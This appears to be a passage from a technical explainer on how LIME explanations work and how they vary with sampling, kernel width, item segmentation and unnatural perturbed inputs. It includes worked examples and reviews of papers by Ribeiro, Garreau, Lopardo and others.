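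**Tables.** LIME turns a number, such as a person's age, into a yes-or-no item because a number can't be present or absent. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the default procedure. LIME divides each numerical column into four ranges, or *bins*, that each contain a quarter of the training data. For every perturbed input, it picks a bin at random in each column. It then draws a value from a Gaussian distribution that has the mean and spread of the training data in that bin and is cut off at the bin's edges. The item is 1 if the new value falls in the same bin as the original and 0 otherwise. An explanation might read "feature 3 being between 1.5 and 7.8 is important".

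Two inputs that fall into the same bin in every column get the same explanation, apart from random variation from sampling. If one of them moves slightly across the edge of a bin, its explanation may change completely. LIME also samples each column independently, so a perturbed input may combine values that never occur together in real data.

The default kernel for tables is wide, so distance has only a modest influence on the fit. If m of a copy's d columns are in a different bin from the original, the package's formula gives the copy a weight of exp(−m/(1.125d)). A copy whose bins all match the original's has a weight of 1, and one whose bins all differ still has a weight of 0.41. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width as √(0.75d), which would raise 0.41 to 0.51.

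Most of the time needed to produce an explanation is spent running the classifier on the copies. In 2016, a laptop took under three seconds to explain one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees, using 5,000 samples. Explaining one prediction of the image network took about ten minutes.

Results labeled "LIME" may come from quite different settings, so a comparison that reports only the name leaves out much of what determined the result. The explanation library Xplique draws 150 samples by default and uses Euclidean distance with a width of 45. The R package lime draws 5,000 samples and measures distance with Gower's formula, which can combine numbers and categories. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) used 200 samples and a width of 0.1.

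### Fitting the three-item bag by hand

We can work through the whole method by hand on the bag from the first section, which has three items with unnormalised attention of 6, 3 and 1 and values of 0, +2 and −4. There are eight ways to keep or remove the items, so we can use every perturbed input once instead of drawing a sample. The classifier recomputes its weights for each input. An empty bag has no weights to compute, so we set its output to 0 by convention.

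First give all eight inputs the same sample weight, as a very wide kernel would. Because each item is present in exactly half of the inputs, its least-squares coefficient is the average output with the item minus the average output without it:

A: (0.2 + 0.667 − 0.571 + 0)/4 − (0.5 + 2 − 4 + 0)/4 = 0.07 + 0.375 = +0.45

B: (0.2 + 0.667 + 0.5 + 2)/4 − (−0.571 + 0 − 4 + 0)/4 = 0.84 + 1.14 = +1.98

C: (0.2 − 0.571 + 0.5 − 4)/4 − (0.667 + 0 + 2 + 0)/4 = −0.97 − 0.67 = −1.63

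The constant is −0.55, so the surrogate is

g = −0.55 + 0.45 z′_A + 1.98 z′_B − 1.63 z′_C

Garreau and Mardaoui prove that image LIME approaches the same difference of averages when the kernel is very wide and there are many samples.

If the kernel is so narrow that only the full bag and the three single removals count, those four outputs determine the surrogate's three coefficients and constant exactly. The coefficients are the removal effects from the first section, −0.30, +0.77 and −0.47, and the constant is 0.20.

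| Items present | Classifier's output | Surrogate, equal sample weights | Surrogate, very narrow kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| A, B | 0.67 | 1.88 | 0.67 |
| A, C | −0.57 | −1.74 | −0.57 |
| B, C | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.50 |
| A | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| B | 2.00 | 1.43 | 0.97 |
| C | −4.00 | −2.18 | −0.27 |
| None | 0 | −0.55 | 0.20 |

Item A has a coefficient of +0.45 in one explanation and −0.30 in the other. Both fits are correct, and more samples would not reconcile them. The sign changes because A only dilutes the other items, so the effect of adding it depends on what else is in the bag:

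- With B and C present, A lowers the output from 0.5 to 0.2, a change of −0.30.
- With only B present, A lowers it from 2 to 0.67, a change of −1.33.
- With only C present, A raises it from −4 to −0.57, a change of +3.43.
- In an empty bag, A changes nothing.

The average of these four changes is +0.45, which is positive only because A dilutes C so strongly when C would otherwise be alone. The narrow kernel uses only the first change, so the negative coefficient is the one to use for judging whether A supported the verdict on this bag. The positive coefficient describes A's average effect over random subsets of the bag, most of which differ quite a bit from the original.

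If the classifier were linear and removed items contributed zero, A's effect would be the same in all four cases, and every kernel width would give the same coefficients. Both vary here because the classifier redistributes its aggregation weights whenever an item is removed.

At LIME's default width for images, with each subset drawn equally often, the result lies between the two extremes:

| Kernel | Sample weights after 0, 1, 2 and 3 removals | A | B | C |
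|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very wide | 1, 1, 1, 1 | +0.45 | +1.98 | −1.63 |
| Default for images | 1, 0.76, 0.24, 0.0003 | +0.32 | +1.61 | −0.76 |
| Very narrow | Only the full bag and single removals count | −0.30 | +0.77 | −0.47 |

In the default explanation, A thus supports the positive class, although removing A from this bag raises the output. A coefficient's sign can also depend on the kernel width with real text. In an example from Mardaoui and Garreau, the coefficient of the word "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They knew of no principled way to choose the width.

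The explanation also depends on how we represent removed items, a choice the user never sees. For example, if we set the empty bag's output to 2 instead of 0, A's coefficient under equal sample weights would drop from +0.45 to −0.05.

The official LIME package returns R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the surrogate accounts for. R² measures fidelity, or how closely the surrogate matches the classifier on the perturbed inputs. A high R² isn't enough reason to choose an explanation, because it reflects the fit only on inputs that carried weight. With equal sample weights, R² is about 0.65. With the very narrow kernel, the fit to the four inputs is perfect, so R² is 1, but the surrogate predicts −0.27 for C alone when the true output is −4.

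A narrow kernel is also less practical for a large input than for a bag of three items. If LIME rarely draws copies with only one or two items missing, few samples have noticeable weight. Garreau and von Luxburg show that the number of samples needed for a stable result then grows quickly, and the ridge penalty starts to pull the coefficients towards zero. Someone who wants the effects of removing single items would do better to compute them directly.

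### Does LIME find the features a classifier uses?

For most neural classifiers, nobody has a list of the features that a prediction depends on, so Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers simple enough to inspect. They used two sets of 2,000 product reviews, one about books and one about DVDs, and trained classifiers on 1,600 reviews from each set to tell positive from negative. One classifier was a sparse logistic regression, which adds up a few word coefficients and converts the sum into a probability. The other was a decision tree, which checks in sequence whether particular words are present. They restricted both so that no prediction used more than ten words, and they treated those words as the correct explanation.

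Ribeiro and colleagues had LIME name ten words for each of the 400 test reviews in a set, then counted what fraction of the correct words were among them. On average, LIME found more than 90% for both classifiers on both sets of reviews. They compared LIME with a random choice of words and two other methods. One approximated the classifier with a single smooth function for all inputs and used its gradient. The other, a greedy method, repeatedly removed the most influential word until the prediction changed. It did much worse on decision trees than on logistic regression, because removing a single word often left the tree's output unchanged. LIME removes many words at once, so it can detect words that matter only in combination.

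The result shows that LIME can find the relevant words in a favourable setting. Both classifiers took as features the words that LIME scored, and logistic regression, unlike a tree, is also close in form to the linear surrogate. Neither classifier computed aggregation weights from the input. LIME also used 15,000 samples per explanation, three times the current default for text, and settings tuned by cross-validation.

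The score was lenient because it counted how many of the correct words LIME found, but not whether their signs, sizes or order were right. When a prediction depended on fewer than ten words, LIME could fill the rest of its list with irrelevant words without lowering its score. In the three-item bag, the explanations from the wide and narrow kernels would both get a perfect score for including A, B and C, even though they give A different signs.

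A second experiment did test the sizes of the coefficients, and included classifiers that are harder to inspect. Ribeiro and colleagues labelled a random quarter of the features untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if it changed when they removed those features. A simulated user then tried to identify such predictions from the explanation alone by subtracting the coefficients of the untrustworthy words. Across four kinds of classifier and both sets of reviews, LIME's F1 score was between 91.8 and 96.7 out of 100. The gradient-based method scored between 81.7 and 94.3, and the greedy method between 45.0 and 58.1.

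The greedy method was at a disadvantage because it gives no coefficients to subtract, so the simulated user rejected every prediction whose explanation contained an untrustworthy word. The comparison between LIME and the gradient-based method is fairer, and LIME's lead there was small on some classifiers. The test defined trustworthiness by removing words, and LIME fits its surrogate to the effects of removing words. The scores therefore show that the surrogate predicts such removals well, but not how it would do with other changes to a review, such as replacing a word with a synonym.

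### Choosing which predictions to explain

A user who wants to judge a whole classifier can't read an explanation of every prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added SP-LIME (SP stands for *submodular pick*), which selects a small set of predictions whose explanations together cover the important features.

SP-LIME first runs LIME on many inputs and arranges the absolute values of the coefficients in a matrix W, with one row per input and one column per feature. The overall importance of feature j is the square root of its column's sum:

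Iⱼ = √( W₁ⱼ + W₂ⱼ + … + Wₙⱼ )

A feature that appears in many explanations therefore tends to score higher than one that appears in a few. The coverage of a set of inputs is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of their explanations. Each feature counts only once, so if the set already contains a review explained by "dull" and "plot", a second review explained by the same two words adds nothing. A review explained by "acting" would add the importance of that word.

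The user decides how many explanations to read, and SP-LIME looks for the set of that size with the highest coverage. Finding the best set is computationally hard, so the algorithm starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the input that increases coverage most. Because the coverage an input adds never increases as the set grows, this method is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. By default, the official package considers 1,000 randomly chosen inputs and returns five explanations.

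Ribeiro and colleagues tested SP-LIME's selection of examples on pairs of random forests that had almost the same accuracy on validation data but differed by at least five percentage points on test data. They had planted ten features that were informative in the training and validation data but useless in the test data. A simulated user marked the planted features that appeared in the explanations and chose the forest that relied on them less. Across 800 runs, LIME with SP-LIME's selection identified the better forest more often than any other combination, and its advantage over random selection was largest when the user saw few examples. They also tested SP-LIME with human participants.

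SP-LIME needs features that mean the same thing in different inputs. The word "dull" is the same feature in every review, but the seventh superpixel of one photograph has no counterpart in another. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested comparing superpixels by properties such as colour, but left selecting images to later work.

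## What does LIME measure in a classifier that uses attention?

LIME draws its perturbed inputs at random, so two runs on the same input give slightly different coefficients. As the number of perturbed inputs grows, the coefficients converge to fixed values that depend only on the classifier, the input and LIME's settings. For some classifiers, these values have a formula that shows what LIME measures.

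Damien Garreau and co-authors have derived such limits for all three kinds of data. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) studied a simplified LIME for tables and found that, for a linear function, the coefficients are proportional to the function's gradient. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, they analysed the default version and gave an explicit limit for other functions too. Garreau and Mardaoui derived the limit for images, which the previous section gave for a very wide kernel.

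Mardaoui and Garreau derived the result for text, leaving out the step that selects a few words and ignoring the ridge penalty. LIME's coefficients then depend on two sets of averages over the copies. The first measures how often words survive together, and depends only on the number of distinct words and the kernel. The second measures how the classifier's output varies with the presence of each word. Both converge as the number of copies grows, so the coefficients do too.

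The theorem's guarantee is far too conservative to use in practice. The number of copies it requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and, at the default kernel width, includes a factor of e¹⁶⁰ (about 3 × 10⁶⁹). In experiments on restaurant reviews with a few dozen distinct words, the default 5,000 copies were enough to bring the coefficients close to the predicted values, but with 50 copies the coefficients varied widely.

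### The limit for text

For a wide kernel and a text with many distinct words, the limit is approximately

coefficient of word j ≈ 3 × (Mⱼ − M)

where Mⱼ is the classifier's average output over the copies that keep word j, and M is the mean of these averages over all the words. A word gets a positive coefficient if the output tends to be higher when that word survives than when a typical word does.

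LIME picks every number of removals equally often, so the copies range from nearly complete to empty. But a copy that keeps word j is likely to keep many other words too. In such a copy, any other word is present with a probability of about 2/3.

An example explains the factor of 3. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a long review contains "dull" and 0 otherwise. Its average output is 1 over the copies that keep "dull" and about 2/3 over the copies that keep any given other word. Multiplying the difference of 1/3 by 3 gives the correct coefficient of 1. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that for this classifier LIME's limit is exactly 1 for "dull" and 0 for every other word, at any kernel width.

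The limit is also linear in the classifier. If a classifier is the sum of two others, its coefficients are the sums of theirs. Mardaoui and Garreau used this property to analyse a small decision tree that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". With 1 for a word that is present and 0 for one that is absent, the tree is

food + about × everything − food × about × everything

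For a long review that contains all three words, and with a wide kernel, their formulas give each word about 1 for a single-word term, 0.5 for a product of two words and 0.3 for a product of three. "Food" therefore gets 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the other two words get 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 each. Removing any one of the three words leaves the output at 1, but LIME still detects them because it removes several words at once.

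Their analysis covers linear classifiers that convert the text to TF-IDF values, which are high for words that are frequent in the text but rare elsewhere, and then rescale the values so that the whole vector has length 1. Deleting some words therefore increases the values of the rest, a complication that also arises with attention. With a wide kernel, LIME's coefficient for a word is about 1.36 times the word's actual contribution to the output.

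On tabular data, LIME provably gives a coefficient of zero to any column the classifier ignores, but Mardaoui and Garreau could not prove the same for words in text.

### A classifier with one attention layer

Lopardo and colleagues applied the wide-kernel formula to a small transformer that judges whether a film review is positive. It works in four steps:

1. The model has a window of 256 positions. Each position gets a vector that combines the word there with its place in the text. If the review is shorter than the window, a placeholder token fills the remaining positions. The same token replaces the words that LIME removes, so it also serves as the *mask*.
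2. Several attention heads work in parallel. Each head computes a key and a value for every position and compares the keys with a single query, which belongs to a special classification token. A softmax turns the results into weights over the whole window, including the placeholders.
3. Each head adds up the values, multiplied by their weights. Call this sum z.
4. A final linear layer multiplies each head's z by a list of coefficients u, and the model averages the results over the heads. A positive result means a positive review.

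The query is the same for every review, and a word's key depends only on the word and its position. A word's raw score therefore doesn't depend on the other words, as in attention pooling, and the other words affect its attention weight only through the softmax.

Lopardo and colleagues first calculated the gradient of the output with respect to a word's vector. For one head, and for a word with weight a and value v, it is

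a × Wᵥᵀu + a × u·(v − z) × Wₖᵀq / √n

where q is the query, n is its length, and the matrices Wᵥ and Wₖ turn the word's vector into its value and its key. The first term is the content path from the first section, and the second is the weight path.

Both terms contain a, so the gradient tends to be larger for words with more attention. Lopardo and colleagues think this partly explains why gradients correlate with attention weights. Jain and Wallace held the weights constant, which removes the second term. Their measure in effect multiplies the remaining term by the word's own vector, so even in this model it would depend on the word's content as well as its weight.

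The gradient is a list of 128 numbers per word in this model, and there are several ways to reduce it to one. Taking its length discards the sign. Another method, *gradient times input*, multiplies the gradient by the word's own vector, and the formula then simplifies to

a × u·v + a × s × u·(v − z)

where s is the word's raw score. The first part, a × u·v, is what the word itself adds to the head's output.

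### The formula for LIME

LIME is harder to analyse because it masks many words at once. Masking changes both a word's exponentiated score and the sum by which the softmax divides it. Lopardo and colleagues argued that in a large window this sum fluctuates little compared with its size, so they replaced the average of the ratio by a ratio of averages. Their result is

coefficient of a word ≈ 3/2 × average over heads of u·(a v − aₘvₘ)

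Here vₘ is the mask's value at the word's position, and aₘ is the weight the mask would receive there if masks filled the whole window. If a word occurs several times, the contributions of its positions add up.

| Method | Quantity for one word in one head | Can be negative | Includes the final layer | Compares the word with a mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | a | No | No | No |
| Gradient times input | a × u·v + a × s × u·(v − z) | Yes | Yes | No |
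| LIME | 3/2 × u·(a v − aₘvₘ) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

LIME and gradient times input share the term a × u·v. A heavily attended word can therefore have a negative coefficient if its value lowers the output. If the final layer cancels a word's value (u·v = 0), the word's own term in LIME's formula is zero however much attention the word gets. Its coefficient is then zero only if the mask's term is also zero.

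LIME's coefficient measures a word's effect relative to the mask, so a word that affects the model much as the mask does gets a coefficient near zero. In the three-item bag, C has a weight of 0.1 and a value of −4. If we replace C with a mask that has the same score, the measured effect of C depends on the mask's value. If that value is also −4, the output doesn't change and C seems irrelevant. If it is 0, the effect is −0.40, and if it is +4, the effect is −0.80. Lopardo and colleagues therefore advise choosing the replacement token with care.

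### Errors in the formula

The theorem includes an error term that should shrink as the window grows, but the published exponent lacks a minus sign. As printed, the error term grows at least as fast as the window length to the power 3/2. The proof gives powers of −3/2 and ε − 2, where ε is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the text length grows with the window.

Restoring the minus sign isn't enough, because the proof bounds the error at each position separately, while a coefficient sums contributions from every position in the window. A single word's weight is roughly one divided by the window length, so the coefficient is small, and the summed errors can be as large as the coefficient.

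What gets lost is the change in the other words' weights. Suppose that every word and the mask have the same value. The output is then constant, however the weights change, and Mardaoui and Garreau prove that LIME gives every word in a constant model a coefficient of zero. The attention formula gives a nonzero coefficient to any word whose weight differs from the mask's. The exact effect of masking one word in one head is

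u·[ g(v − z) − gₘ(vₘ − z) ] / D

where g and gₘ are the exponentiated scores of the word and the mask, and D is the sum of all exponentiated scores after the replacement. Both values count only as differences from z. If we set gₘ to zero, this becomes the formula for removal effects from the first section. The published formula is a good approximation to the pattern of LIME's coefficients when u·z is close to zero, and can be misleading when it isn't.

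The factor of 3/2 is also wrong under the theorem's own conditions. The theorem assumes that the text fills only a small share of a very large window, so masking some words barely alters the effect of masking another. The effects then add up almost as in a linear model, and LIME's coefficient for a word is the effect of masking it, with a factor of 1. The proof arrives at 3/2 because it treats all numbers of removals as equally likely among the copies that keep a given word, although those copies tend to have fewer words removed. Using the correct probabilities changes a 1/2 in the derivation to 1/3, which changes the factor from 3 × 1/2 = 3/2 to 3 × 1/3 = 1.

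A real review can fill much of the window, and the factor can then rise above 1. If the words have higher scores than the masks, masking some words increases the weights of the rest, much as deleting words increases the remaining TF-IDF values. Unlike a common factor, the missing z can change the signs and the order of the coefficients.

### How well it matches LIME in practice

Lopardo and colleagues trained the model on 20,000 film reviews and compared their formula with the official LIME package on the test set of 25,000. The mean Euclidean distance between the two lists of coefficients, taken over all the words of a review, was 0.808, with a standard deviation of 0.219. This distance is hard to interpret because they don't report the typical size of the coefficients. Spread evenly over 99 words, the mean distance would correspond to a difference of about 0.08 per word.

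They also plotted the formula's predictions for one negative review with 99 distinct words, and these were close to the results of five LIME runs. The largest coefficients were around 1 in absolute value, so errors of 0.08 would matter little for the words with the largest coefficients but a good deal for the rest. They ran LIME with its default kernel width, although the formula assumes a very wide kernel.

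The theorem also assumes that no word occurs twice. When LIME masks a word that occurs many times in a document, it changes many positions at once, and the sum of the exponentiated scores may no longer be nearly constant. Film reviews often repeat words, and the test-set comparison included reviews that did. Lopardo and colleagues conjecture that the formula holds as long as no word is repeated too often.

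The default package also differs from the theory by deleting words instead of masking them. In this model, deleting a word moves the later words forward and adds a placeholder at the end of the text. The placeholder is also the mask, so the main difference is that the later words change position.

The three-item bag is outside the theorem's range. If we draw copies of the bag as LIME does for text and use a very wide kernel, we can compare the exact limit with the formula:

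| Item | Weight | Weight × value | Published formula | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | +0.28 |
| B | 0.3 | +0.60 | +0.90 | +1.82 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.60 | −1.80 |

The earlier fit gave +0.45, +1.98 and −1.63 because it used all eight subsets equally often. The formula gets the signs of B and C right but makes both coefficients much too small, and it misses the effect of A entirely. With only three items and no placeholders, the sum of the exponentiated scores falls from 10 to 1 when only C is left, and C's weight rises from 0.1 to 1. The bag also breaks the assumption that a replaced item keeps a score of ordinary size, because we removed the items and they no longer took any share of the attention.

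No such formula exists for deeper models. In an appendix, Lopardo and colleagues trained a classifier with six layers and six heads per layer, which reached 82.22% accuracy. On a single review, they compared LIME's coefficients with the first layer's attention, averaged over its heads. The correlation was −0.424, or 0.672 when they ignored the signs of the coefficients. They attribute the negative correlation to the model classifying the review as negative. Attention may thus have partly indicated how much a word mattered, but one review is too little to generalise from, and the test did not compare LIME with the formula. In slides from January 2025, Lopardo and colleagues still listed more layers, non-linear steps and skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, as future work.

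The 2024 paper favours gradients and LIME over plain attention weights, while the slides conclude that the methods differ greatly and that none is clearly preferable. The formulas support the paper's view for finding out whether a word pushed the output up or down, since an attention weight alone has no direction. They don't settle whether LIME or a gradient is better, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to a word, while LIME estimates the effect of replacing the word in texts that are missing many other words too.

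### What the coefficient leaves out

LIME's coefficient for a word combines the word's attention weight with its value. A coefficient of 0.2 may belong to a word with a large weight and a weakly positive value, or to one with a small weight and a strongly positive value. LIME can't distinguish these cases because it is fitted only to the classifier's outputs.

The coefficient also doesn't explain how the network arrived at the weight. Suppose one classifier attends to "dull" because it is an adjective and another because it is a rare word. If both assign the same scores and values to the words of this review and to the mask, they give the same output for every perturbed copy, and LIME's coefficients are the same for both. The two classifiers could still give very different outputs for a review that contains a rare noun.

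In a deeper network, the attention weight of one word can depend on the content of another. Masking "not" in "not bad" might remove the direct contribution of "not", change the representation of "bad" and alter the attention that "bad" receives. LIME combines these effects into a single coefficient for "not", except for any part of the interaction that it assigns to "bad".

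## How much does a LIME explanation depend on chance, settings and unnatural inputs?

Drawing more perturbed inputs brings LIME's coefficients closer to the limits described in the previous section. It doesn't change the limits themselves, which depend on LIME's settings and on how the classifier responds to inputs unlike anything in its training data.

### Random sampling

By 2019, researchers had noticed that LIME coloured the same superpixels differently from run to run, and one group proposed merging the pictures from several runs to make the differences less noticeable to users. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) investigated the causes instead.

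Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, measured how much LIME's explanations vary between runs, using a random forest that classifies breast tumours as benign or malignant from 30 measurements. They ran LIME 100 times on one tumour, with 1,000 perturbed inputs and five selected features per run. Only three features appeared consistently, and even their order varied.

They also explained a recurrent network that predicts sepsis from 25 measurements over 24 hours, so LIME chose from 600 features. They compared runs using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features that two lists share by the number that appear in either list. Two lists of five features score 0.67 if they share four features and 0.25 if they share two. The table gives averages over all pairs from 20 runs.

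| Case | Same top feature, LIME | Overlap of top five, LIME | Same top feature, S-LIME | Overlap of top five, S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, one tumour | 0.61 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Recurrent network, patient 1 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Recurrent network, patient 2 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

These three cases are small, and 1,000 samples is a fifth of the official package's default for tabular data. Sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so the default would have cut the noise by a little more than half.

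S-LIME sets LIME's sample size by testing whether the choice of features is stable. When LIME selects features with Lasso, it adds them roughly one at a time, choosing the feature most correlated with the surrogate's remaining error. Before accepting a feature, S-LIME tests whether its lead over the runner-up would probably hold in a new set of samples. If not, S-LIME estimates how many samples it needs, draws them and starts again. If the lead is half as large as the test requires, relative to the noise, it needs four times as many samples. The test might never separate two equally important features, so the user caps the number of samples. The cap was 10,000 for the forest and 100,000 for the recurrent network. The test applies only to which features are selected and doesn't control the error in their coefficients.

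BayesLIME, which Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, introduced, keeps LIME's coefficients and adds a credible interval to each, meaning a range that should contain the limit with a stated probability. The number of samples needed for a 95% interval is approximately

n ≈ 4s² / ( π̄ × (W/1.96)² )

where s² is the surrogate's weighted mean squared error, π̄ is the average sample weight and W is the distance from the coefficient to either end of the interval. (The paper calls W the width, but the formula fits half the width.) LIME therefore needs more samples if the surrogate fits badly or if most copies have little weight. Halving W takes four times as many.

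The intervals were about right. Slack and colleagues computed 95% intervals from 100 samples, and these contained the coefficients computed from 10,000 samples 91% to 97% of the time across two tabular datasets and eleven classes of image. For images of handwritten 4s, reaching the loosest precision they tried took between 200 and 5,000 samples, depending on the image, and stricter levels took up to 20,000. Any fixed default will therefore be larger than necessary for some inputs and too small for others. BayesLIME can also choose its samples, running the classifier mainly on copies for which the surrogate's predictions are most uncertain. On photographs of French bulldogs, the error estimate settled within a couple of hundred runs of the classifier when samples were chosen this way, compared with over 1,000 for random sampling.

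Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, moved the kernel into the sampling step, so that a narrow kernel no longer wastes most of the copies. GLIME's binomial version draws close copies more often and weights them all equally. For a kernel that depends on the number of removed items, this amounts to keeping each item independently with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−1/σ²))

With unlimited samples, GLIME gives the same result as LIME. At a kernel width of 0.5, about half of GLIME's copies of an image with 40 superpixels are unaltered, and most of the others are missing one or two superpixels. Ordinary LIME almost never draws such copies, so GLIME is a practical way to get a local explanation, meaning one based on copies with very little removed.

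In the paper's main comparison, on 100 photographs with a kernel width of 0.25, LIME's top-20 lists had an overlap of only about 0.4 between runs, even with more than 2,000 samples, while GLIME was stable with 200 to 400. Tan and colleagues call this width LIME's default, but their formula measures distance by counting removed superpixels, so a copy missing just one has a weight of about 0.0000001. The official package uses cosine distance, which gives a copy missing half its superpixels a weight of about 0.5 at the same width. So the comparison tests LIME with an extremely narrow kernel. By the paper's formula, GLIME at this width would alter only about one copy in 440,000 for an image with 20 superpixels. A few hundred copies would almost certainly all be identical to the original photograph, and GLIME's runs would then agree whatever the classifier does.

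### Settings and small changes to the input

Choosing a kernel width involves a trade-off between stable explanations and local ones. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) analyses C-LIME, a variant that perturbs inputs with random noise of standard deviation σ. It proves that the explanation changes by at most G/(2σ) per unit of change in the input, where G is the classifier's steepest gradient. Increasing σ tightens this bound, so neighbouring inputs get more similar explanations, but each explanation then averages over a larger region. OptiLIME, another variant, searches for a kernel width that balances stability against fit.

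No width works best everywhere. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, tried six widths on five datasets and three kinds of classifier, and measured the typical difference between the probabilities from LIME's surrogate and from the classifier. For a neural network on wine data, this error rose from 0.064 at a width of 0.1 to 0.811 at 4. For a naive Bayes classifier on records of liver patients, it was 0.449 at 0.3 and 0.023 at 4. Always guessing 0.5 can't be off by more than 0.5, so some of these surrogates were less accurate than that guess. The region used to measure the error also grew with the width, so a small error at a narrow width shows agreement only in a tiny region.

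The choice of items matters as much. In the three-item bag, the kernel width alone changed the sign of A's coefficient, and so does a coarser division of the bag. Suppose that B and C form a single item, as when a segmentation algorithm puts two image regions into one superpixel. Only four perturbed inputs remain, and with equal sample weights the coefficients are

A: (0.2 + 0)/2 − (0.5 + 0)/2 = −0.15

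B and C together: (0.2 + 0.5)/2 − (0 + 0)/2 = +0.35

When the three items were separate, LIME gave A +0.45, B +1.98 and C −1.63. The merged item gets exactly the sum of B and C, so one small number hides two large, opposite effects. A changes sign because LIME no longer tests it with C but without B, the only case in which adding A raised the output. Neither division is wrong, and the classifier is the same in both. For a photograph, the segmentation algorithm's settings determine the division, and few users examine them. For a table, the bin edges determine it.

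Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, changed the input instead of the settings. For each input x they looked for a nearby input x′ that maximises

‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where e(x) is the list of importances in the explanation. A large value means that a tiny change to the input produces a very different explanation. On a two-dimensional toy dataset, LIME's explanations barely moved for a linear classifier but varied considerably between neighbouring points for a small neural network. On images of handwritten digits, a little random noise hardly affected the network's probability for its predicted class, yet LIME's explanation sometimes changed dramatically. LIME was the most sensitive of the methods they tested on digits, and methods based on gradients generally did better than those based on perturbation.

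Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola attribute the variation in LIME's explanations to its coarse superpixels, since changing one coefficient recolours a whole region. Random sampling probably contributed as well. Two runs on the same image already differ, and dividing that difference by a tiny distance between inputs gives a large number. The paper doesn't separate the two effects, so its results can't show how much variation would remain with unlimited samples.

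They also asked whether an explanation should be more stable than the classifier it describes. A developer debugging a classifier that reacts to background noise needs to see the noise in the explanation, while someone using the classifier to learn about a disease would rather see only the patterns that persist across similar patients. An explanation's stability also depends partly on the classifier. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) proves for several explanation methods, including SHAP, that locally smooth classifiers lead to more stable explanations.

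### Inputs unlike the training data

LIME fits its surrogate to the classifier's outputs on altered inputs, such as a review with half its words removed. A classifier that learned only from complete reviews or whole photographs was never trained to handle such inputs, so its outputs on them may be close to arbitrary. In the three-item bag, A's positive coefficient depended on the outputs for C alone and for A with C. If every bag in the training data held hundreds of items, neither input would resemble anything the network had learned from.

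LIME's altered copies can be very far from the original. Tan and colleagues treated each photograph as a vector of pixel values and found that the distance between the original and LIME's copies was typically about 0.7 times the original vector's length. Setting every value to zero would give a ratio of 1. Removal tests, which researchers use to judge explanations, have the same problem. A developer can mislead LIME by building a model that behaves differently on such unnatural inputs, and Slack and colleagues expect BayesLIME to share this weakness.

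One experiment in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) tested whether a surrogate's average fit describes its fit near the explained input. Burger trained a small neural network on two-dimensional data, chose 50 points where it was undecided between the classes, and fitted a logistic surrogate around each one using 3,000 random points. The mean squared difference between the surrogate's probability and the network's was 0.109 near the explained point, but 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood. Only 4.3% of the random points fell in this inner region, while 78.3% fell in the outermost one, where the fit was best. The surrogate's error was lower than the error from always predicting the average probability, by about 74% overall and 26% near the explained point.

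This experiment shows that a surrogate can have a good overall score, such as the R² that LIME returns, and still fit poorly at the one input the user asked about. However, the experiment did not use LIME. Its surrogates had no kernel to give nearby points more weight, and points on the decision boundary are probably the hardest to fit.

Burger then checked how often random sampling produces odd or impossible records. In the breast tumour data, a tumour's mean radius and mean perimeter are almost perfectly correlated. Adding independent noise to them put 66% of the samples in regions where real tumours are rare, compared with 12% for noise that preserved the correlation. For radius and texture, which are only weakly related, both kinds of noise put about 7% of samples in such regions. In the Adult census dataset, 73% of samples broke a hard rule, mostly by having negative capital gains or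 losses, and preserving correlations didn't help. Most people have zero for both, so symmetrical noise makes at least one of them negative three times out of four.

The 73% figure applies to plain Gaussian noise on five numerical columns. Only 0.2% of samples from LIME's own sampler broke a hard rule, but Burger tested it on six columns that excluded capital gains and losses.

In the main experiment, Burger used those six columns, which included age, working hours and occupation, to explain 250 predictions of a random forest. Burger kept LIME's kernel and linear surrogate, switched off the bins and varied only the source of the 1,500 samples. For the reference, Burger sampled complete real records from the 150 closest to the person whose prediction was being explained. Burger then compared each surrogate with the forest on 50 similar people from held-out data, and used a separate detector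 to flag samples unusually far from real records.

| Source of samples | Top feature differs from reference | Distance between coefficients | Held-out squared error | Flagged as anomalous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records (reference) | – | – | 0.0064 | 4.2% |
| Real records, drawn again | 8.0% | 0.019 | 0.0064 | 4.2% |
| Same records, all columns shuffled | 20.4% | 0.060 | 0.0066 | 4.8% |
| LIME's own sampler | 90.0% | 0.247 | 0.0172 | 35.9% |

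Repeating the draw changed the top feature in 8% of cases. Shuffling the columns, which breaks the links between features such as age and marital status, changed it in 20% but left the error almost the same. LIME's own sampler changed the top feature in 90% of cases, and the error was 2.7 times as large. The detector flagged over a third of the samples from LIME's sampler, compared with 10.1% of the real records that Burger had set aside.

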